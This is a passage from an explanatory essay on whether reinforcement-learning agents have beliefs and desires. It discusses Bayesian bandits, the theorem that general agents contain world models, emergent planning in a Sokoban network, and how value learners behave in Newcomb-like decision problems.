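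The Bayesian bandit player's counts clearly have the first two marks. They track the arm's payout rate, and they persist while the player pulls the other arm. They lack the third mark because all the evidence comes from one source, the results of pulls, though the player could start with a prior based on a technician's report. The same counts, three wins and one loss, would also help the player decide whether to bet against the arm or how much to pay for another try.

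These probabilities are also about something other than reward. From its prior and its counts, the player can work out that there is a 51% chance that the uncertain arm's true payout rate is above 68%, which would make it the better arm. With one pull left, the player should still choose the known arm, because the uncertain arm could be much worse. An action value of 0.667 wouldn't include that 51% probability. On a functional view of belief like Dietrich and List's, the player has a simple credence about a very narrow subject.

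How the player chooses also matters. The Bayes-optimal players that Mikulik and colleagues built for comparison looked up precomputed Gittins indices instead of working through a sum like the one for two pulls. Such a player has the same counts, but the value of a win is already included in the scores in its table. If that value dropped to 0.9, someone would have to rescale the scores before the player could respond to the change. So the player has something like a belief, but its utilities belong to whoever calculated the table.

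The trained network also has a state that tracks the arms and persists between pulls. In the corridor task, the hidden state even combines an early clue with a record of the agent's own movements. The fourth mark is harder to establish. The bandit network's only inputs are its actions and rewards, so an engineer can't inform it that wins have dropped in value. It would have to receive rewards of 0.9, which never occurred in its training on win-or-lose arms. The rats that fell ill could at least learn about the food away from the lever. (Some agents receive their goal as an input, which makes a fairer test possible, as the next section describes.)

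Decoding a belief from the network's hidden state doesn't show that the network has that belief. Anyone with the right prior can calculate a probability of 2/3 from a notebook that lists three wins and a loss, but the notebook has no credence. The same is true of the random networks. For the network itself to have the credence, its state must also affect its choices as a credence of that strength should.

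Mikulik and colleagues came close to testing this when they set the network's state to match a given set of counts and examined what it would do. These tests gave weaker results than their others. But the weaker results don't refute the idea that the network has credences, because the researchers filled the remaining dimensions of the hidden state with average values, which could have produced combinations that never occur in normal play.

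Neuroscientists face a similar problem. Icard describes evidence that human perception weights cues such as sight and touch by their reliability, as Bayesian calculation would require. Researchers still dispute whether the brain stores the relevant probabilities explicitly and, if so, where. Much of the evidence that the brain stores probabilities and utilities separately also fits a simpler hypothesis, that it stores expected utilities directly, as a Q-learner does.

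An engineer can avoid some of this doubt by building the separation into the agent. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual hidden state with two parts, an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and the agent chooses its actions from these. The labels don't guarantee that the second part measures uncertainty. One would have to check that it falls when good evidence comes in, and that the agent becomes more willing to give up reward for information when this measure is high.

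The closest thing to evidence of more general use comes from Kuo and colleagues' transfer tests. They trained networks on the moving tiger with clues that were right 70% of the time, then tested them without further training on clues that were right 80% of the time. The predicting network scored a near-optimal average of −15.9, and the network trained only by reward averaged −25.6. In another test, networks learned the oracle task with the prize always behind one of arms 1 to 5, then had to learn it with arms 6 to 10. The predicting network adapted much faster. These results suggest that learning to predict the world produces more reusable states than learning from reward alone, even when both networks do equally well on the task they trained for. But both tests involved the same kind of goal as the training, so they don't show that the network could use its beliefs for a new purpose.

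## Agents that can reach many goals, and the world model in their policies

The delivery robot's engineer has to retrain it if she wants it to pursue something other than the dock. Other agents, called goal-conditioned agents, take their goal as an input alongside what they observe, so the same trained system can deliver a parcel in the morning and go back to its charger at night. They allow a fairer test of whether a system can use what it has learned for a new purpose.

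*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of goals, an observer can work out the probabilities that govern its environment from its policy alone. The proof covers any such agent regardless of its design or training, so it applies to model-free agents too.

### What counts as a capable agent

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random.

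The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can form a sequence of sub-goals, and sequences can be joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Which is better depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

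The agent's chance of success on every goal up to some depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ (delta) is the failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent plans or that its preferences obey any axioms.

### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

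Suppose the delivery robot is goal-conditioned, and someone frees it whenever it gets stuck in the short corridor. An engineer sets it a strange goal. It must flash its left or right light, and then try the corridor 20 times. It succeeds if it flashed left and gets through at most 16 times, or if it flashed right and gets through more than 16 times.

The robot gets through 85% of the time, which gives it about a 65% chance of getting through more than 16 times, so it should flash right. If the engineer raises the threshold to 17, the chance of exceeding it falls to about 40%, so the robot should flash left. The lights only commit the robot to one result or the other and have no effect on the corridor.

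An engineer who doesn't know the probability can try every threshold and see where the robot switches from right to left. A perfect robot switches at the median number of successes, which is 17 here. Richens and colleagues subtract a half and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of (17 − 0.5)/20 = 0.825. The engineer can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole model.

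An imperfect robot might switch at the wrong point, but it would be close to the right one. If δ is 0.5, it could switch at 16, 17 or 18, so the estimate would be between 0.775 and 0.875. Any other switching point would make its chance of success less than half the best possible chance for at least one threshold.

### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability is at most

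√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability and n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent is competent. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. For P = 0.5 and no failures, depth 51 gives a maximum error of √(0.5/50) = 0.10. Depth 201, which allows 100 attempts, gives 0.05. An agent that did only a quarter as well as the best policy at depth 201 would bring the maximum error back up to 0.10.

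The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the maximum error at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent's policy might be the same as if the event never happened.

For any δ below 1, the maximum error approaches zero as n grows. But *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that responds only to its goal and the current state can't keep to any fixed δ below 1 at every depth. Small shortfalls can compound, so if an agent does 90% as well as possible at one step, and a goal requires it to repeat that step 50 times, its chance of success could be about 0.5% of the best possible.

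Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. An agent that uses websites, for example, might model logging in accurately and everything else poorly. Their procedure needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's model of an environment whose dynamics are already known.

### Agents with immediate goals or only one reward

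The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. If the robot is such an agent and its goal is to reach the dock, it needs only to take the action with the best chance of getting there on that step. It would take the same action whether that chance was 0.85 against 0.3 for the alternative, or 0.02 against 0.01.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy for immediate goals cannot be used to bound any transition probability, even if the policy is optimal for every such goal. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal for these goals, whatever the transition probabilities. An agent with only immediate goals therefore need not encode a world model.

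Most of the agents in earlier sections fall in between, because they pursue a single reward over many steps. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much information the best policy for one reward function contains about the environment. If all environments are equally likely to begin with, it contains exactly n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

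With 20 states and 5 actions, it takes about 46 bits to write down which action a policy takes in each state, while the full set of transition probabilities consists of 1,900 independent numbers. A Q-learner that has found the best policy for one reward may therefore reveal very little about its environment. A model of the environment becomes recoverable when one policy has to serve many goals.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

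Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It uses agents' choices between a run of successes and a run of failures instead of counts of successes. A perfect delivery robot would choose to aim for 11 successes in a row (a 17% chance) over one failure (15%), but for one failure over 12 successes in a row (14%). These two choices show that the probability of getting through is between about 0.844 and 0.853.

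The agents learned from records of random behaviour lasting between 500 and 10,000 steps. For each length, Richens and colleagues trained ten agents on different records. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three of the lengths.

| Greatest goal depth in the test | 500 steps of experience | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
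| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, however much experience they had, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The recovered models were still fairly accurate. As agents with more experience became competent at deeper goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the result that requires a low failure rate only on average.

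For a given amount of experience, testing the agent on deeper goals soon stops reducing the error, presumably because the remaining error comes from the agent itself. With 100 combinations of state and action, an agent can try each one only about five times in 500 steps.

An important limitation of the experiment is that its agents were model-based. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing world model from an agent's choices alone, but not that model-free training produces one.

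### Savage's theorem and the good regulator

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but those probabilities may bear no relation to the real environment, and an observer can fit a world model and a utility function to a policy that acts at random. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in that environment. They also know the agent's goal. A choice depends on both probability and utility, so they can work out the probability once the utility is fixed, whereas inverse reinforcement learning typically takes the environment's probabilities as known and infers the utility.

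The procedure can also recover an agent's mistaken beliefs if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. But this assumes that the agent has such a model.

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is a much older attempt to show that competence requires a model. Its slogan is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed response as a model.

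But the response could be the same in every state. If constant heating happened to keep a room's temperature as steady as possible, a heater stuck on would count as a model of the room. Nayebi notes that a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails once a task requires several coordinated steps.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a world model. They don't claim to have proved that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense.

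Suppose an engineer extended the list of R-Max's choices from an earlier section to cover every goal and every history. A machine that followed the list would be as capable as R-Max, and anyone could recover the 0.85 by asking it to flash its lights. But the machine would only look up entries, without predicting anything. Such a list would be impossibly long, so a real system that handles many goals probably has to store something more compact and calculate from it. That is a good reason to expect a capable agent to contain a working model, but it isn't part of the proof.

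A good enough decoder can read beliefs out of even an untrained network. The procedure avoids this problem because Richens and colleagues use it on every agent without fitting it to any of them, so the information must come from the agent's policy.

A sceptic could also object to the goals, because asking the robot whether it would rather get through at most 16 times or more than 16 times is close to asking it for the probability. It is then not surprising that a robot that always chooses well reveals the probability. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural. Richens and colleagues reply that the goals are simple navigation tasks, that the proof needs only a small set of them, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. This is plausible, but nobody has identified a set of everyday tasks that would force an agent to encode a complete model.

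### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which light to flash would do at least half as well as the best policy, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

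Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so a blind robot that moves at random will eventually make its 20 attempts, and only its choice of light matters. The goal concerns the real corridor, so the robot can achieve it without finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only what the robot observed, a blind robot could be optimal without encoding any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

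Nayebi approaches hidden states through bets about future observations. A bet on whether something will happen reveals only whether its probability is above one half. Nayebi describes two environments in which the best bets are always the same although the probabilities differ. The remedy, which resembles Savage's method, is to have the agent choose between the event and each of ten lotteries with evenly spaced odds. If it always chooses correctly, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

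An agent also needs memory when some states are hidden. Suppose the robot's camera gives the same view after two different journeys, and a door ahead is open 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases will win only half its bets about the door on average, when it could win 90%. Nayebi proves that an agent with a low enough failure rate can't confuse many such cases. But this result applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test, and the agent can ignore any others without failing more often.

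*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that must work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same place, a nearly optimal agent must reach that place with a different memory in each environment.

An experiment tested this in a corridor that ended in a fork. The agent knew which arm to enter, but the "up" and "down" controls were swapped in half of the environments. The agents learned by forms of Q-learning, so the experiment concerns model-free training. Across eight training runs, agents with a memory reached the correct end 75% to 88% of the time. An agent without a memory reached it 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

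When the agents first reached the fork, Yamin and colleagues couldn't tell from the agents' internal states whether the controls were swapped, since the agents had no evidence yet. After an agent with a memory had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier predicted this from the agent's internal state with 97% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 50% for the agent without a memory.

Yamin and colleagues also trained a network to predict the agent's next position from its memory and its action. This reduced wrong predictions at the fork from 46% to 17% for one agent with a recurrent memory, but brought no improvement for the agent without a memory. Their theorem about such predictions is weaker than it looks because it assumes that one can already predict from the memory how well each action would do on a set of goals about the next step, which comes close to assuming a model.

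### Planning in a Sokoban agent

Stronger evidence that a model-free agent can look ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned to play with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board. The network has three layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move. No part of it was designed to predict what a move would do.

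By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested whether the agent's network represented, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Linear decoders predicted both far more accurately from the network's activity than from the board itself.

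Together, the decoded directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network begins a direct route that can't work and replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

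To test whether the plans affected behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the agent as never using the short route and as setting off along the long one. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route, with the figures for random alterations of similar size in brackets.

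| What took the long route | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95% (34%) | 90% (30%) | 99% (28%) |
| A box | 56% (32%) | 73% (31%) | 81% (4%) |

A researcher can use the decoded routes to predict the agent's moves, and changing the routes changes what the agent does for the rest of the level. The theorem about policies can't provide this kind of evidence. The agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when its plans became decodable.

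The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a bad route disappears. The game also has no chance events, so we can't tell from it whether the network would weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether model-free agents generally learn to plan.

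### Where the goal comes from

In goal-conditioned agents, information and motivation can change separately. If an engineer replaces the goal of reaching the dock with the goal of avoiding it, a capable agent changes course at once, without trying the corridors again. A Q-learner with one table can't do this. The goal-conditioned agent also uses the same information about the corridors for many different decisions, which is one of Icard's marks of a belief-like state.

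It is less clear that the goal is a desire. In the theorem, success in effect has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, so an option's expected utility is its probability of success. Whoever sets the goal chooses this utility function. The theorem doesn't require the agent to rank one goal above another or to have any goal when nobody supplies one.

On a functional view like Dietrich and List's, it may not matter that the goal comes from outside the agent, because the goal motivates action for as long as the agent has it. People also adopt goals from others, as an employee does when her manager asks her to book a room. But she usually has a further reason for doing so, such as wanting to keep her job. Similarly, one could treat the agent's input as information about what someone has asked for, and say that its only desire is to do what was asked. The agent's choices under each goal fit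 both this description and one in which its desires change with the goal.

The Sokoban agent's goal came from training instead. When Bush and colleagues changed its plans, it took a worse route but still pushed the boxes onto their targets, so they had changed how it pursued its goal but not the goal itself. They didn't identify any internal state that represents a solved puzzle as worth reaching. Without one, nobody can test whether changing the value the agent places on solving the puzzle would change its plan.

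Nayebi suggests that competent agents may also have to develop something like moods or bodily drives. If an agent's tasks come from a mixture of conditions that call for opposite bets, its memory must track which condition the agent is in. Nayebi compares this to the way emotions and bodily needs influence behaviour across many tasks. But the conditions in the proof differ in how likely an event is, not in how much it is worth, so this memory is closer to a belief about the agent's circumstances than to a drive like hunger.

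## Value learners in Newcomb's problem

The delivery robot's short corridor is equally bad whatever policy the robot follows. But some environments contain people or programs that predict what an agent will do and act on the prediction. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Philosophers use it to decide between two versions of decision theory that treat causes differently, which raises the question of how either version applies to a learner that has no view about causes.

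### What an act causes and what it indicates

A predictor examines you and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. You then choose, knowing all this and that the predictor is usually right.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
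| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The boxes' contents are fixed by the time you choose, so whatever they contain, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one. But people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that the two formulas differ in a single term. If s is the hidden state (here, whether the opaque box is full), the value of act a is:

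Evidential: Σ P(s | a) U(a, s)

Causal: Σ P(s) U(a, s)

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. On the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. The causal formula uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. If that probability is 0.5, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. Taking both is also worth 1,000 more at any other probability. The theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because evidential decision theory then favours taking one box.

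Everitt and colleagues balance this with a case that makes evidential decision theory look bad. A parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. You can pet a kitten, which is pleasant and can't infect you. Petting it is evidence that you already have the parasite, so evidential decision theory advises against it, which seems silly.

In a 2009 survey of 931 people that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that you should take both if the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, but only one if it simulates your thoughts. In that case you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice causes the box to be filled.

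### What a record of payoffs measures

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times. Its table has an entry for taking one box and an entry for taking both, each the average of the payoffs that followed that choice. The table contains nothing about the predictor or the boxes' contents. Which choice the learner comes to prefer depends on exactly what the predictor predicts.

An *act predictor* predicts each actual choice, including choices the learner makes at random. If it is right 90% of the time, the entries approach 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, so the learner takes one box. These are the expected payoffs that evidential decision theory uses, because the average payoff after a choice estimates the expected payoff given that choice. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) proves more generally that repeating whatever has worked well in similar problems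 leads to evidential decision theory.

A *policy predictor* knows how likely the learner is to take one box, but not which choice it will make on a given occasion. Call that probability p, and suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. At p = 0.7, taking one box pays 700,000 on average and taking both pays 701,000. At any fixed policy, both boxes pay 1,000 more. But the average payoff of the policy as a whole is

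1,000 + 999,000 × p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 1,000,000. Always taking both earns 1,000. The learner's table can't represent this, because it has entries for choices and none for policies.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues consider the policy predictor more realistic for AI. A program's choices can be random for practical purposes, but anyone who has its source code may still be able to work out the probabilities. An act predictor would also need the program's random numbers, which it could get by running an exact copy.

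The same learner would pet the kitten. When it explores, a random number generator picks the action, and the parasite doesn't influence the generator. At any fixed policy, the learner is therefore infected equally often whether it pets the kitten or not, just as random assignment in a medical trial makes the two groups alike. Its average rewards for the two actions differ only because petting is pleasant. So a single learning rule leads to the choice evidential decision theory recommends when the learner faces an act predictor, and to the choice causal decision theory recommends about the kitten. The cases differ in whether the hidden state is correlated with the learner's individual choices.

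### Policies that a value learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study the general case, which they call a Newcomblike decision process. It is a Markov decision process except that the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action.

Their practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose it chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably look better, because the car avoids accidents and loses little time. But if many such cars always drive carefully, people learn that they can safely cut in front of them, and the cars' journeys take longer. Driving carefully corresponds to taking both boxes, since it is better on any given day but worse as a known policy.

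Bell and colleagues ask which policies a value-based learner, such as a Q-learner, can settle on. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected return *given that the agent follows that policy*. Always taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, the opaque box is empty, and taking both yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Always taking one box is not, because the opaque box is then full and taking both would yield 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000.

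"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy if it meets two conditions. Its probability of choosing an action with the highest stored value must approach 1, and its stored values must become accurate whenever its policy converges. A strongly ratifiable policy takes only actions that are best given that policy. To see why the result holds, suppose the policy converges but still takes some action that is worse than another, given that policy. The stored values eventually reflect the difference, so the probability of the worse action falls to 0, which contradicts the assumption that the policy still takes it. Q-learning meets the accuracy condition if the learner keeps exploring, its learning rates fall suitably, and small changes in policy have only small effects on the environment.

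Such a learner therefore can't converge to an optimal policy in Newcomb's problem with a policy predictor, because the only optimal policy is to take one box, and that policy isn't ratifiable.

A learner that stops exploring can settle on a slightly wider range of policies. If it always takes one box, it never learns that taking both would add 1,000. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner must still settle on a weakly ratifiable policy, one where all the actions it continues to take are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action qualifies.

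Even this weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In one of their examples, action A always pays 1 more than action B, but both payoffs fall steeply as the agent's probability of choosing A moves away from one half:

payoff of B = −100 × (P(A) − ½)²

The best policy chooses A 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5 on average. A learner can't settle on this policy, because A is visibly better than B. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always to choose A, which earns −24.

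Some philosophers think that rational decisions must be ratifiable, and would count the theorem in the learner's favour. That is harder to accept in this example, where the ratifiable policy turns a small gain into a large loss.

The trouble comes partly from what the table lists as options. If its two entries were for the *policies* of always taking one box and always taking both, and the learner followed one policy at a time, those entries would approach 1,000,000 and 1,000. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work usually found that learners of this kind converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares whole policies. With 1 in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one, it takes one box whenever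 the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the optimal choice. However, its designers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

### Learners that keep changing their policy

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will converge. Suppose an ε-greedy learner with a learning rate of 0.1 takes its top-ranked choice, currently one box, in 95% of rounds. The policy predictor fills the opaque box in 95% of rounds, so the entries approach 950,000 for one box and 951,000 for both. Once the entry for both is higher, the learner favors taking both, and the predictor fills the box in only 5% of rounds. The next time the learner takes both boxes, it probably gets 1,000, which lowers that entry to 856,000. The entry for one box is still 950,000, so the learner goes back to favoring one box.

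This learner will spend most of its time taking one box, even though that policy isn't ratifiable. It does well because its table is out of date. Whenever taking both boxes has the highest value in the table, the predictor immediately starts leaving the opaque box empty, but the entry for one box still reflects rounds when it was full. If a learner changes its probabilities gradually, both entries can keep up with the predictor. Taking both boxes then stays 1,000 ahead at every stage, so the learner takes both more and more often, and the opaque box is increasingly likely to be empty.

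Bell and colleagues also describe problems in which the best policy is ratifiable but some learners still can't reach it. In Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, waits in one of the two cities. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. An ε-greedy learner never gives its two actions equal probability once its exploration rate is low, so it can't converge to any policy.

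A softmax learner, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its stored values, can do better. When Bell and colleagues changed the rewards so that the best policy was to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But in another problem, with three actions, the only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third, and a softmax learner that comes close to this policy moves away again. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

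In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the learner does. In simulations, ε-greedy learners cycled through the three moves, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that even the overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors never converge.

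### When an overseer sets the reward

So far the reward has been the money in the boxes, but it could instead be a score that an overseer awards after looking at what the agent did. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an overseer who awards the expected value of the designer's utility function, and an agent that maximises the score it expects. The overseer can estimate utility causally or evidentially, and the agent can estimate its score either way, so a decision theory can apply in two places.

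If the overseer sees the payoff before scoring, the agent's decision theory determines the choice, rather than the overseer's. The score is the money the agent receives, so the agent faces the original Newcomb's problem, in which a causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one.

If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent chooses. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an evidential overseer awards a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because its choice causes its score. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty awards 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so causal and evidential agents alike take both boxes.

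A causal overseer agrees that once the agent has taken one box, 900,000 is the best estimate of what it has won. But if she awards that score, she trains the agent to choose in a way she considers irrational. To avoid doing so, she would have to give an inaccurate score.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of its situation, and leaves open which decision theory describes existing learning algorithms. If the overseer sees only the choice and always gives the same score for the same choice, a value learner faces an ordinary two-lever problem and will learn to take whichever option the overseer scores higher. Its choice then reflects a decision theory, but it is the overseer who uses that theory to calculate the scores, and the learner has only the scores.

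### Several decisions in a row

Reinforcement learning agents usually make many decisions, and Everitt and colleagues show that evidential decision theory then has two versions. An agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, or it can treat its whole plan as evidence. Causal decision theory has only one version, because a causal agent never treats what it is about to do as evidence.

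The two evidential theories disagree in a longer version of the kitten problem. The agent may meet a kitten later, and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The agent loses 4 units of utility if it is treated and 10 if it is ill, and it starts with a 50% probability of having the parasite. An agent that considers only its next action expects to lose 5 without treatment, so it sees the doctor. An agent that considers its whole plan reasons that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, which suggests that it is healthy. It then considers the parasite unlikely enough to skip the doctor, even though its only new evidence is its own plan.

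A Q-learner resembles the agent that considers only its next action, since it stores values for single actions rather than whole plans. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. A Q-learner facing an accurate predictor should also learn to refuse. After looking, taking both boxes pays 1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the learner comes to take both. The predictor comes to expect this, so the learner ends up assigning a low value to looking.

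Everitt and colleagues' mathematics helps explain why the resemblance is limited. They show that averaging a model's hidden states into one leaves the probability of every observation unchanged. This makes no difference to an agent that treats its next action as evidence, but it can change what a causal agent does, because with only one hidden state the causal theory gives the same answers as that evidential theory. The two theories can therefore differ only when a model contains information about hidden causes, which observed frequencies don't supply. A Q-learner's table has no hidden states, so nothing in it could make the learner causal rather than evidential.

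### Planning without causal knowledge

In *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, Shaffer (2009) argues that this kind of ignorance makes decision theory a doubtful model of planning, in machines as well as people. In one of Savage's examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. Savage assumes that a rotten egg would ruin the omelette. Shaffer points out that the cook has to know this, and that under different laws of nature the same egg might improve the omelette.

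Shaffer holds that a rational agent needs a probability for every statement of the form "if I did this and the world were like that, this would result". The simplest proposal is to use the conditional probability of the result given the act, but David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probability of a conditional can't in general equal a conditional probability. Shaffer finds the alternatives unsatisfactory too, and concludes that decision theory may be false as an account of deliberation. He prefers rules of thumb and agents that act first and see what happens.

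Q-learning is a good example of acting first. In an ordinary Markov decision process, it can find the best actions without assigning a probability to any "if" statement. This supports Shaffer's claim that an agent can do without causal knowledge. But it weakens his case against decision theory, because the expected utility formula correctly describes what the learner's values converge to. His objection is much stronger against the mentalistic reading of decision theory, which requires the agent itself to have the probabilities.

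He also underestimates how much causal information a learner can get from acting. Random exploration lets a learner measure the effects of its actions without representing them as effects, as with the kitten. But it can't measure the effect of the learner's *policy*. As a gradual learner shifts towards taking both boxes, both of its entries fall, and it can't discover that its own shift is the reason. An agent with a causal model that included the predictor could work this out, but it would have to acquire that model or start with one, as Everitt and colleagues' causal agents do.

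### What the description predicts

A decision theory can describe an agent that doesn't represent any decision theory, but calling a value learner "causal" or "evidential" is a poor way to predict what it will do next. An engineer who saw the learner take one box with an act predictor might call it evidential and then wrongly expect it to leave the kitten alone. The label "causal" doesn't fit either, because a causal decision theorist would take both boxes with either predictor, while the learner takes only one with the act predictor.

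The engineer can predict more if she knows what the learner's averages measure, which depends on whether the hidden state is correlated with individual choices or only with the policy, and on whether the stored values keep up as the policy changes. Suppose a learner facing a policy predictor has settled on taking both boxes, apart from an occasional random choice. The engineer then gives the predictor the learner's random numbers, so that it predicts every choice correctly. The next time the learner happens to take one box, it gets 1,000,000. At a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for one box rises to at least 100,000, while the entry for both is close to 1,000. The learner will take one box from then on, although nothing in its table represents the predictor or the change.

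## Language models trained by reward

Unlike a value learner, which can't represent the predictor in Newcomb's problem, a large language model can describe the predictor, calculate what each choice is worth on either theory, and state which boxes it would take. If Davidson was right that only creatures with language have beliefs, these systems meet a necessary condition for belief that rats don't, but his argument doesn't show that language is sufficient. A model may still produce its sentences without having any stable set of beliefs and desires, and researchers have tried to test for one by offering models choices.

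### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict text by a very large number of authors. The trained model can plausibly continue almost any document, from a recipe to a conspiracy theory.

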